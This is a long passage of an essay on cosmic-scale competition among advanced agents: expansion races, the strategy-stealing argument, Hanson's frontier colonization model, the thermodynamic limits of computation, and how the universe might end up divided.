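The speed of light ends exponential growth much sooner than that. Once an agent has used the matter near it, it can grow only by reaching more. If it spreads outwards at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and doubles whenever its radius grows by 26%. The next doubling takes 260 years after 1,000 years of spreading, and 260,000 years after a million.

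From then on, the speed of an agent's frontier matters more than how fast it can multiply, because unclaimed matter goes to whoever arrives first. Suppose B's probes have a lead of 10 light years over A's and fly in the same direction, but slightly more slowly. A overtakes them after these distances:

| How much slower B is | Distance B travels before A overtakes it (light years) |
|---|---|
| 1 part in 100 | 990 |
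| 1 part in 1 million | 10 million |
| 1 part in 1 billion | 10 billion |
| 1 part in 1 trillion | 10 trillion |

Cosmic expansion puts everything beyond some billions of light years out of reach, so the last of these handicaps, one part in a trillion, would never matter. In an endless universe without that limit, even a handicap this small would eventually be decisive.

### Growing first and enjoying it later

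B can nearly eliminate its handicap by postponing its gardens. A probe has to carry star maps, factory designs and the software to run the factories, so an instruction to plant gardens later adds a negligible amount of data. That instruction could even be replaced by one to obey whatever orders arrive after the probe. B then expands exactly as A does, and starts its gardens only where further growth can no longer win any territory.

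Assadi dates the first argument of this kind to 2012. He adds that it may require people to give up consumption now for benefits in the far future, which they may be unwilling to do. An ideal agent that cares equally about gardens at all times would be willing to make that trade.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states the general idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a corresponding strategy that captures about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in board games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

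Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each of the 100 parties can expect an equal share of the future, so humans can expect to keep 99% of it. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor, who made it for games in which the players divide a fixed total.

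If the assumption holds, competing agents keep the shares they start with. Agents with good goals have no advantage, so paperclip maximisers that start with half of everything should expect to end with half.

The total may not be fixed, however. A commenter on a talk by Joe Carlsmith raises the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at close to the speed of light. An agent with very few resources might be able to start one and destroy everyone's share. Strategy stealing wouldn't protect the other agents, because being able to start a collapse themselves wouldn't help them stop one.

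Patience gives an agent an advantage. Suppose two groups each hold half of all resources. One saves everything for the far future, while the other spends nine tenths of its share now. The second group then holds only 9% of what remains. Christiano accepts that those who care more about the long term may gain in this way, but regards it as a one-time shift that doesn't change the later dynamics. Wei Dai replies in a comment on the post that a single shift could still lose much of the universe's potential value, if the impatient group would have chosen to save more after proper reflection. Ideal agents don't have this problem, because they spend early only if they want to.

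### Goals that can't wait and rules that get in the way

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith distinguishes who does the work from whose values direct it. He thinks biological humans will be unable to compete as workers once much more capable machines exist. Machines that faithfully pursued human values might still be competitive. But he argues that some values could put even a perfectly aligned machine at a disadvantage because of what those values require.

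Some goals can't be postponed. An agent that wants the people alive today to live well has to feed and house them today, and it can't make up for their deaths with anything it builds later. It also has a weakness that a paperclip maximiser doesn't have, because rivals can attack or threaten the fragile biological bodies it protects. The burden depends on the size of the protected group and on the agent's total resources. Keeping one planet pleasant would take a tiny share of those resources once the agent had spread to other stars, but it could be a serious burden in the first few years, when the whole economy is on that planet.

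Other agents refuse to use certain strategies. One that never lies can't copy a rival that expands by deceiving everyone it meets. Or the most competitive strategy may cause what an agent wants to prevent. If the most efficient way to run a colony involved huge numbers of suffering workers, an agent opposed to suffering couldn't adopt it without defeating its own purpose. Carlsmith points out that the success of liberal societies, which people sometimes find reassuring, is evidence from only about a century and a small part of the range of possible political systems.

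He lists several more advantages that an agent without good values might have. It might not care whether its copies kept its goal, so it could skip checking them. It might act without stopping to reflect, or its values might be easier to spread by persuasion. These advantages matter less among ideal agents, which copy themselves faithfully without effort, reflect without losing time, and have goals that persuasion can't change. But unlimited computation and perfect alignment don't help an agent that has to use its resources now or that won't adopt the winning strategy.

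Carlsmith also admits that his argument is a little unfair, because he can choose the rival, and for almost any set of values one can imagine another with an advantage over it. In real competition, agents face only rivals that actually exist, and those rivals may have scruples and weaknesses of their own. He also doesn't think agents can be ranked in a single order of competitiveness, since A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A.

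### The race at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled what colonists would do at the edge of an expanding wave. Space in the model is nearly empty except for oases, such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, starts a colony, and the colony later launches seeds of its own. Many seeds die on the way. If a colony has *R* resources available for launching, each seed costs *C*, and colonists have to launch *A* seeds for one to survive the flight, the average number of survivors is

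*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

Selection at the frontier favours the colonists that advance fastest on average, counting both flight time and the time spent growing at each oasis. They also have to replace themselves, so *G* must be at least 1. If colonies at the front averaged more than one surviving seed, some could launch a little earlier, accept slightly fewer survivors and pull ahead, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until, on average, only one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to found another colony.

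This can be wasteful. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose seeds fly 10 light years at a time, and a new colony starts with one unit of resources, which doubles every year.

| | Slow seeds | Fast seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of light speed | 50% | 80% |
| Cost of each seed | 1 unit | 16 units |
| Seeds launched per survivor | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Total cost | 1,000 units | 128,000 units |
| Years of growth before launch | 10 | 17 |
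| Years in flight | 20 | 12.5 |
| Years per generation | 30 | 29.5 |

Colonists that use fast seeds spend 128 times as much to advance less than 2% faster, and selection still favours them.

Tough seeds are also very valuable. In Hanson's example, a trillion plain seeds are worth no more than a million seeds that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far. This follows if the risk of a fatal collision is the same for every mile. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the risk per mile raises the chance of survival to one in a million, and halving the risk again raises the chance to about one in a thousand.

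Hanson expects few colonists to stay far behind the front of the colonization wave, and those few to hurry after it. The wave could therefore leave whole regions quiet and their vast resources unused. He suggests that such a wave might already have passed Earth without leaving anyone here.

The model assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed oases, which seems plausible when seeds travel at a large fraction of light speed. It also assumes that technology has stopped improving. In a later version, Hanson (2008) supposes that this happens after a million years of searching, and that nearly all colonists then have the same technology. Finally, the model assumes that the wave has travelled long enough, and that colonists' values vary or mutate enough, for the fastest strategy to appear and take over.

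Perfect copying removes the mutation but probably doesn't prevent the race. Agents that can foresee the result will choose the fastest strategy on purpose, because slower seeds would arrive at stars that others had already taken. Hanson's result concerns how colonists at the frontier behave, so it is compatible with many ultimate goals. For example, an agent that wants gardens can race as hard as any other and later make them with the resources that remain behind the front.

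Racing still destroys resources that everyone wanted. Suppose A and B will each get half of a region whether they both race or both travel slowly, but racing burns 40% of every star. If they race, each ends up with 30% of the original resources instead of 50%. If only one of them slows down, it loses territory to the other. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about it because everyone would prefer an agreement to slow down. Agents could make such an agreement binding if they can read each other's code or merge into a joint successor.

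### Agents that want only to expand

An agreement to slow down offers nothing to an agent that values expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith calls such agents locusts. A paperclip maximiser wants galaxies to turn them into paperclips, so it loses something when the race to expand destroys them. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Carlsmith compares cooperating with a locust to cooperating with DefectBot, which defects whatever anyone else does.

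The advantage this gives locusts depends on how much speed they can gain. Patient agents will also burn a star if the extra speed wins them more than a star's worth of territory. Only locusts will burn one for less, and this additional burning is likely to add the least speed. Near the speed of light, extra energy adds very little speed. Raising a probe from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy and makes it only 0.9% faster. After that, no amount of energy can add more than another 0.1%.

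Even a 0.1% speed advantage could matter over long distances. A locust a million light years behind a more frugal rival would catch up with it after about a billion light years. If burning more matter would increase speed by only another part in a trillion, frugal agents can safely forgo it.

Locusts might win the race to unclaimed galaxies, and they might also take galaxies that others have already settled. Carlsmith isn't confident that defenders will have the advantage in space, though people often assure him that they will. If attackers have the advantage, everyone else will have to put resources into weapons that locusts are happy to build anyway. The commenter who raised vacuum decay puts the chance that defenders have the advantage at perhaps 80%, and so expects unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by about 20% on average.

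### Values that competition might produce

A future that locusts had won might still contain some things people value. Carlsmith points out that locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep becoming more intelligent. If every mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, they would be conscious. But if consciousness uses resources without helping them compete, competition would tend to remove it. Assadi cites Nick Bostrom's extreme case, in which digital minds lose all conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete economically. Even if digital minds stayed conscious, their working lives could go badly, since selection for harder work might favour minds that are terrified of doing their jobs poorly rather than minds that enjoy them.

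Competition doesn't necessarily eliminate variety. Many species of plankton coexist even though they compete for the same sunlight in much the same water. One reason for such variety is that a strategy may do worse as it becomes more common. In the game of Chicken described earlier, a tough demand does better than a modest one when more than half of an agent's opponents are modest, and worse when fewer than half are. If the more successful strategy always spreads, the population settles at half tough and half modest. Even in this varied population, about a quarter of all meetings end in a fight between two tough agents.

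Human kindness also emerged from competition. People who help one another can do things that individuals can't, and affection, guilt and anger at cheats help keep a group working together. Competing machines might develop something similar for the same reasons. This is most likely when they gain from working together, meet often enough to remember who cheated, and have roughly equal power, since an agent that can overpower all the others combined has little need of their goodwill.

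Because people have limited computation, a rule such as "never steal" also saves them from working out each time whether they would get away with it. An agent with unlimited computation could do the calculation every time. It might find that cooperating was always best, as two FairBots do, and behave perfectly towards its equals without caring about them. It would have no such reason to be kind to anyone too weak to help or harm it. Agents that already care about the weak would continue to do so, because their goals don't change, but competition wouldn't reward them for it.

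Markets don't solve this problem either. Carlsmith notes that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the resources behind them. Two unconscious agents, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples, could trade profitably while nobody had a life worth living.

### Ways to end the competition

Assadi describes three conditions, any of which could prevent an evolutionary future, and finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid such a future if none of them holds.

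- **World government.** A government with a monopoly on force could ban practices that help those who adopt them but lead somewhere nobody wants.
- **Strong coordination.** Many separate parties could agree to restrain themselves and enforce the agreement without a central authority.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** If conquest were nearly impossible, agents could ignore their competitors and live as they liked.

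The probability of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that no world government forms, times the chance that strong coordination fails without one, times the chance that defence lacks a strong advantage when both are missing. If someone puts each of these chances at one half, the probability is at least 12.5%. To bring this lower bound below 1%, they would have to think each condition nearly 80% likely to hold, given that the previous ones had failed. Assadi uses the calculation to show how confident people have to be before they can dismiss an evolutionary future, and doesn't argue for any particular figures.

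The history of life and of human societies gives some reason to expect a world government. The largest units have grown from single cells to animals, and from small bands to superpowers. However, no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even if one did for a million years before breaking up, competition could still shape nearly all of the time life on Earth has left.

Small groups have coordinated without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the scheme themselves. Agents could divide unclaimed galaxies before setting out, and would then have no reason to race. But a fisher can see at once if someone has taken his spot, while a colony would learn of a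 cheat's launch only years later, shortly before the probe arrived.

Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents because they had a defensive advantage. For a long time, nobody had ships that could reach them. Assadi suggests that patient groups might compete hard until defence becomes strong enough to protect them, and only then turn to what they value. If distance or the expansion of the universe eventually makes galaxies safe from attack, such groups would only have to survive until then.

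### What control would cost

Agents that all lose by racing might need only a way to trust one another, but locusts don't lose by racing, so everyone else would have to prevent them from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith considers bans on creating agents with such goals, as well as limits on reproduction, space colonisation, technological progress and military build-up. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to Cronus in Greek myth eating his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

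Central control could produce a tyranny, or an authority that protects itself by stopping all experiment and discovery, though its supporters usually imagine it being used well. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals, and that stagnation might even help it last. Hanson has the opposite worry, that a world government might slowly decay for lack of competition. Perfect alignment would prevent officials from pursuing their own goals, but it would also make a bad ruler's orders easier to carry out and harder to reverse.

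The commenter's estimate allows a rough comparison of these dangers. If unrestrained locusts would destroy 20% of the future's value on average, an authority certain to stop them would be worth having only if its own chance of destroying all of that value were below 20%. People should be willing to accept a greater risk of tyranny if they think attackers will have the advantage in space, or if they think victorious locusts would fill the universe with suffering, which would be worse than leaving it empty. Carlsmith thinks that locust futures might be acceptable, but that the best futures would need considerable restraint on competition despite the dangers. In the discussion, he accepts that this resembles the targeted limits liberal democracies place on markets.

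Enforcement would also have to begin early. Once a locust has launched a probe at close to the speed of light, nobody can catch the probe from behind, and it needs to reach only one unguarded star to start copying itself. An authority would therefore have to control every possible launch site before anyone knew whether attack or defence had the advantage between galaxies.

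## Physical limits and the final division of resources

Agents that win territory still have to decide how and when to use it. No real agent has unlimited computation, because energy, temperature and distance limit how much it can ever calculate. The same factors also affect which agents will meet and how long they can trade or fight afterwards.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In principle, a computer can carry out most logical steps without using up energy, as long as it could also run them backwards. It can't do this with erasure. Once a computer resets a bit to 0, nothing in it shows whether the bit was 0 or 1 before. The second law of thermodynamics then requires the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of something else to rise by at least as much. If the computer gets rid of this entropy as heat, into surroundings at temperature *T*, it has to spend at least

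*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per degree. This is Landauer's bound, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who derived it in 1961. The radiation that fills space today has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero (3 K). At that temperature, one joule pays for about 3.5 × 10²² erasures. At half the temperature it pays for twice as many.

An agent can avoid many erasures by keeping all its intermediate results and then running the computation in reverse to clear them. But it has to erase bits to correct errors, which eventually occur in any memory. If its energy is finite and it can't cool below some temperature above absolute zero, it can perform only a finite number of erasures.

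### Sleeping until the universe is colder

The background radiation cools as the universe expands, so an agent that wants to compute as much as possible might do better to wait. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates that the radiation will reach its lowest useful temperature, about 2.7 × 10^(−30) K, in 1.4 trillion years. It can't get colder than that because accelerating expansion itself produces faint radiation at a constant temperature. One joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. On these figures, converting the Earth's mass into energy then would power more computation than converting the mass of the whole observable universe now.

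An animal aestivates when it sleeps through a hot summer. The aestivation hypothesis is that advanced aliens are sleeping through the universe's current hot period, which would explain why nobody has seen any. It requires that some civilisations matured long before humanity, spread over large volumes, solved their internal coordination problems and can hold their territory against others. At least some of them must also choose to sleep and be almost invisible while they do. They would leave machines on guard, because otherwise latecomers could take everything. They wouldn't need to put out the stars, since an average star radiates away less than 0.1% of its mass in its lifetime.

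The factor of 10³⁰ is a theoretical maximum. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that below about 10^(−8) K, quantum tunnelling causes more memory errors than heat does. In their more realistic example, a civilisation runs at this temperature on the matter of a whole supercluster of galaxies and uses about as much power as a large power station. It achieves 10⁹³ erasures, if its matter lasts the 10⁴⁴ years or more that this takes. Its gain over computing at 3 K is a factor of about 300 million. At the lowest temperature it could achieve 10¹¹⁵ erasures, but it would need 10¹⁷ years to get rid of the heat from each one.

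Even these budgets are small compared with what some models of ideal agents assume. Suppose a bounded FairBot looks for a proof by checking every possible string of symbols, and erases one bit for each string. With 10⁹³ erasures, it could check every string of about 309 bits, or 39 characters of ordinary text. With 10¹¹⁵, it could check every string of about 48 characters, so even an enormous increase in resources adds very little to an exhaustive search. Reversible computing would reduce the number of erasures, and a clever search would skip most of the strings.

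### Why waiting may gain nothing

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that the resource an agent actually uses up is negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. Erasing one bit takes one bit of negentropy, whatever the background temperature.

An agent with a hot tank and a cold tank can use the heat flowing between them to drive an engine. The engine powers the agent's computer as it erases bits, and the unwanted entropy goes into the cold tank, until the tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits the agent can erase depends only on how far the tanks were from that state at the start. The background radiation doesn't affect this number, so it is the same today as in a trillion years.

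The argument for waiting wrongly assumes that unwanted entropy has to go into the background radiation. The universe is full of matter at different temperatures that can also absorb it. An agent gives up a later gain by computing now only if it lets heat escape into radiation it doesn't control. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting pays off only after an agent has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to equilibrium.

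At that point the remaining matter is all at one temperature, *T*(R), and the agent can only exploit the difference from a background at temperature *T*. If the matter has heat capacity *C*, the number of erasures is

*N* = (*C* / *k* ln 2) × (*T*(R)/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*(R)/*T*))

The second bracket is 0.31 if the matter is twice as hot as the background, and 992 if it is a thousand times as hot. A patient agent therefore gets about 3,200 times as much from the same matter. An impatient agent that exploits each small fall in temperature as it happens gets almost nothing beyond the first 0.31. But as long as some matter remains unclaimed, an agent can use it to build insulated boxes of background radiation, and use these in place of the second tank. The cooling of the universe therefore gives agents another reason to take as much matter as possible, but no reason to sleep before they do.

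The same reasoning covers an agent that wants gardens, because friction from moving matter uses up negentropy just as errors in a computer do. Working slowly can still save negentropy. If each operation takes time τ, friction uses *a*/τ and the errors that build up in the meantime use *b*τ, so the total is smallest when τ = √(*a*/*b*). Bennett and colleagues warn that their model treats the background very simply, and that a more realistic model might overturn both their conclusions and those they criticise. For the universe as it is now, however, their reply seems to remove most of the reason to wait.

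### How far an agent can reach

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, apparently because of dark energy, whose nature is unknown. Nothing that leaves here today will ever reach places beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, therefore distinguishes the affectable universe, the part a civilisation can still influence, from the observable, eventually observable and ultimately observable universes.

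The observable universe extends about 47 billion light years in every direction, according to Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite?* (2023). The physicists Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, put the limit for a signal sent today at about 18 billion light years, which is only about 6% of that volume. Probes are slower than signals and reach less. These are the limits that Sandberg and colleagues use, with distances measured as they are today:

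| Speed of probes (share of light speed) | Greatest distance (billion light years) | Matter within reach (50% speed = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 1 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 99% | 13.3 | 36 |

Even an agent without rivals has a reason to hurry. A probe travelling at 99% of light speed needs about nine times as much energy as one at 80%, but it can reach more than five times as much matter. The extra energy is small compared with the gain, because the probes weigh almost nothing compared with the galaxies they reach.

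Gravity holds some groups of galaxies together, but everything else will drift out of contact. Krauss and Starkman calculate that distances between separate groups will eventually double about every 12 billion years. In 150 billion years, light from outside the local supercluster will arrive stretched by a factor of 5,000. In a little over two trillion years, its wavelength will be larger than the observable region, and it will be undetectable from here. Sandberg and colleagues cite work suggesting that the Milky Way and its near neighbours will be cut off even from the rest of their supercluster within 100 billion years.

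How much this isolation matters depends on the agent's goal. An agent that wants beautiful gardens can plant them in galaxies it will never hear from again. An agent that wants all its knowledge in one place gains little from settling beyond its home supercluster unless it can bring the matter back in time. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that it could bring back only 7.7% of the mass within reach, because it would have to use the rest as fuel. That would still be about 2,700 times the mass of its home supercluster. The estimate assumes that the agent can burn dark matter and thin gas as well as stars, and the total falls about a hundredfold if it can't.

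### When civilisations would meet

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate how long an expanding civilisation would take to meet another. In their model, some civilisations spread at the same speed, visibly change the space they control, and die out only if another displaces them. New ones appear at random, but only in unclaimed space.

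The chance that advanced life has appeared on a planet rises steeply with time. Suppose advanced life needs *n* unlikely steps, each of which would normally take much longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance that all of them have happened by time *t* then grows as *tⁿ*. With six steps, doubling the time makes advanced life 64 times as likely. Medical researchers use the same formula for cancer, which typically needs several rare mutations in one cell.

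By this reasoning, humanity appeared surprisingly early. Most stars last longer than the Sun, some of them about two thousand times longer, so life on their planets would have far more time to complete the hard steps. Unless there are few hard steps and long-lived planets are unsuitable for life, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that finds it apparently empty must have appeared before then.

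They estimate the model's three parameters as follows:

- **The number of steps.** The timing of events in the Earth's history suggests a value between 3 and 12, with 6 as a cautious middle estimate.
- **How often expanding civilisations appear.** They treat humanity's date as a typical date for one to begin, whether or not humans ever expand.
- **The speed of expansion.** Large alien territories should be visible in the sky if they spread slowly. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so most places from which someone could see them are already occupied. Since nobody has seen any, they probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

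With six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated civilisations first meet another between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years after they begin. With twelve steps and three quarters of light speed, the range is 0.2 to 0.9 billion years. If civilisations stop where they meet, each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Based on the galaxy density in the same paper, a lone agent whose probes flew at 99% of light speed could reach about 20 billion. Rivals would therefore limit even the largest of these civilisations to less than 0.2% of the galaxies it could have reached alone.

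The expansion of the universe will take 100 billion years or more to separate the galaxies. If the model is right, civilisations would also meet early in that period and remain neighbours for a very long time.

The most doubtful assumption is that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the absence of visible civilisations doesn't rule out machines that expand quietly. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes expansion makes are subtle, the empty sky is no longer evidence that expansion is fast. Slower expansion would make territories smaller but would not change when they met.

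They also describe the model as probably too simple. It treats one civilisation's date as a fair sample and assumes that every civilisation expands at the same speed. The formula for how often civilisations appear fits worst if humanity is among the first, which is also when the wait would be longest and the territories largest. The puzzle about humanity's date is much weaker if planets of long-lived stars can't support advanced life. The model also doesn't predict what civilisations do when they meet.

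### Whether computation could go on for ever

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life could have infinitely many experiences using a finite amount of energy. As Krauss and Starkman restate his argument, Dyson assumed that experience depends on how a mind is organised and not on what it is made of. If a mind and its surroundings cool to half their temperature, the mind thinks half as fast and uses a quarter of the power, so each thought uses half as much energy.

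The difficulty is getting rid of heat. A mind's heat output falls with the square of its temperature, but the rate at which it can radiate heat falls with the cube, so a very cold mind that stayed awake would warm up again. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The mind wakes for a shrinking share of the time and goes on radiating while it sleeps. If its temperature falls as *t*^(−*p*), and its share of time awake falls at the same rate, then up to constant factors

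experience = ∫ *t*^(−2*p*) d*t*

energy used = ∫ *t*^(−3*p*) d*t*

The first total grows without limit if *p* is at most one half, and the second stays finite if *p* is more than one third. Any value in between will do. With *p* at 0.4 and a start at time 1, the totals are:

| Time | Experience so far | Energy used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 45 | 4.5 |
| 10¹⁰ | 495 | 4.95 |
| 10¹⁵ | 4,995 | 4.995 |

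The mind never uses more than 5 units of energy, but its experience grows for ever.

The accelerating expansion of the universe prevents a mind from thinking forever on a finite supply of energy by running ever colder. The expansion produces faint radiation at a constant temperature, and the mind can't run colder than that without using energy for refrigeration. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts.

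Krauss and Starkman argue that the plan would fail even without acceleration. A sleeping mind needs an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break, with nobody awake to repair it. A mind made of finite matter also has finite memory, so it has to erase old memories to form new ones. Each erasure leaves it in a lower energy state, and a finite system has only finitely many of those. The mind could perhaps shuffle the same data forever without erasing anything, but Krauss and Starkman don't count that as life.

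*The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports Dyson's reply that the core of his argument survives if analogue computers replace digital ones, but adds that his scenario still fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) points out that the future depends on what dark energy is and that its effect may change with time, so the acceleration may not continue. If it ended, there would be no minimum temperature, but alarm clocks would still break and memory would still be finite. These limits are remote in any case, since Krauss and Starkman expect energy to last for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

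### Whether the far future is zero-sum

Suppose that agents have divided up all the matter within reach and have nothing left to discover. Each has arranged its territory as well as possible by its own standards. Agents make every trade that benefits both sides, until eventually none remain. After that, an agent can gain only if another loses. Some people conclude that the far future will be zero-sum, with nothing left to do but fight over shares.

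One reply to this is that agents could agree on all their trades at the beginning, in contracts that cover everything up to the end of the universe. They would then make no new deals but would still be cooperating under the old ones. Similarly, two countries that have removed every barrier to trade have no more trade agreements to sign, but both would lose a great deal if they stopped trading.

Agents may also differ in what they can do. Among ideal agents, most such differences should disappear, since each can copy the others' best designs, but differences due to location would remain. For example, Sandberg and colleagues note that a black hole of a billion solar masses is colder than the background radiation, and will remain so for another 520 billion years. An agent that owned one could sell cooling to its neighbours for as long as they were within reach.

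Larger projects might be more efficient. If one computer the size of ten galaxies does slightly more computation per unit of negentropy than ten galaxy-sized computers, its owners gain from sharing it for as long as it runs. But a signal takes 326 million years to cross a supercluster, so sharing helps only with work whose parts hardly need to communicate.

Bennett and colleagues' account of negentropy suggests a further gain, because two agents can each exhaust their own resources and still have something to trade. Suppose A has used up every temperature difference in its own territory, which is now at 4 K throughout, and B has done the same at 1 K. Neither can do anything more alone. If they let heat flow between them through an engine, they can go on erasing bits until both are at 2.5 K (assuming equal heat capacities), when this gain runs out too.

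The replies show that agents could cooperate for a very long time, but not that new gains will keep appearing, and in a finite universe they presumably won't. Once two regions can no longer affect each other, their owners can neither trade nor fight. Only agents in the same gravitationally bound region remain in contact.

Agents that cooperate only because they fear retaliation could stop cooperating before they drift out of contact. Two neighbours that are drifting apart will have a last exchange. If both know when it will be, each should defect in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the exchange before it, and the same reasoning extends back to the first, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known final round. Agents that have merged, or that can verify each other's programs, don't need the prospect of another exchange to cooperate.

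### Why fighting can still be a mistake

Even if the argument about trade is right, it implies only that no available change benefits everyone. Some changes, such as war, may still make both sides worse off. Suppose A holds 60 of 100 galaxies, B holds 40, and neither can gain except at the other's expense. A war would destroy 10 galaxies, and A would win the remaining 90 with probability 0.6. A then expects 54 galaxies from fighting and B expects 36, so both prefer the present division.

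If A were strong enough to gain by attacking, B would do better to hand over a few galaxies than to fight. The bargaining range described earlier would shift in A's favour, but it would contain settlements that both prefer to war. Private information or an inability to commit can still prevent a settlement, and having nothing left to trade solves neither problem.

Sandberg and colleagues give some reasons to expect peace at the borders between civilisations. When two large civilisations meet, each can draw help only from as far away as its messages have had time to travel. Both spread at about the same speed, so the resources they can bring to the border are nearly equal. A defender can also destroy what it is about to lose, so the attacker would use up resources and gain nothing. Agents that plan to use their resources later also have little reason to use them up now, unless doing so prevents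 a greater loss.

This does not protect a civilisation whose neighbour wants its resources destroyed. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering and meets another that plans to create a great deal of it. The first would consider scorched earth a success. Agents that value expansion for its own sake are less of a problem here than in a race for unclaimed territory, because they gain nothing from a galaxy whose resources have been destroyed.

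### How the universe might end up divided

In one possible end state, everything within reach serves a single goal. This requires that the agent's copies stay faithful to the goal and that there are no rivals with other goals. Hanson and colleagues' estimates suggest that rivals are likely on the largest scale, but a single goal could still determine how millions of galaxies are used. If the goal concerned local things such as gardens, the agent would repeat the best design in every island, and the islands would eventually lose contact with each other. If the goal required everything to stay in contact, the agent would gather what matter it could into one place and leave the surrounding space nearly empty.

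Agents could also negotiate a mixture, using the same resources for several goals or exchanging territory to suit each one. Suppose B will use A's galaxies for 200 billion years, and promises to build gardens for A in its own galaxies after that. If their territories have separated by then, A can't see whether B keeps its promise or punish B for breaking it. A would therefore want B to build the gardens first, or want the two of them to merge into a joint successor that values gardens for their own sake. They could also exchange colonies while they can still reach each other's territory, so that each has its own agents there.

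The remaining possibility is that each agent keeps its own region and uses it only for its own goal. This is the likely outcome if the agents' goals give them nothing to gain from trade, or if negotiations fail without leading to war. The regions would be large if copying is reliable, and much smaller if goals drift. Cosmic expansion will eventually make borders between islands permanent, which Sandberg and colleagues note might be welcome to agents afraid of invasion. Expansion doesn't protect a border within an island, so the agents on either side have to keep the peace themselves for as long as they last.

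The universe could contain all of these at once, with one goal in the middle of a territory and mixtures near its borders, where contact lasts longest. Races and wars would leave some regions burned out. Whatever agents build will also need maintenance. Sandberg and colleagues repeat Dyson's observation that over about 10⁶⁵ years even solid matter flows like a liquid. An agent that wanted paperclips would have to keep spending energy to maintain their shape, if its matter survived that long. With a finite supply of energy, it would have to choose between making more paperclips and preserving fewer for longer.
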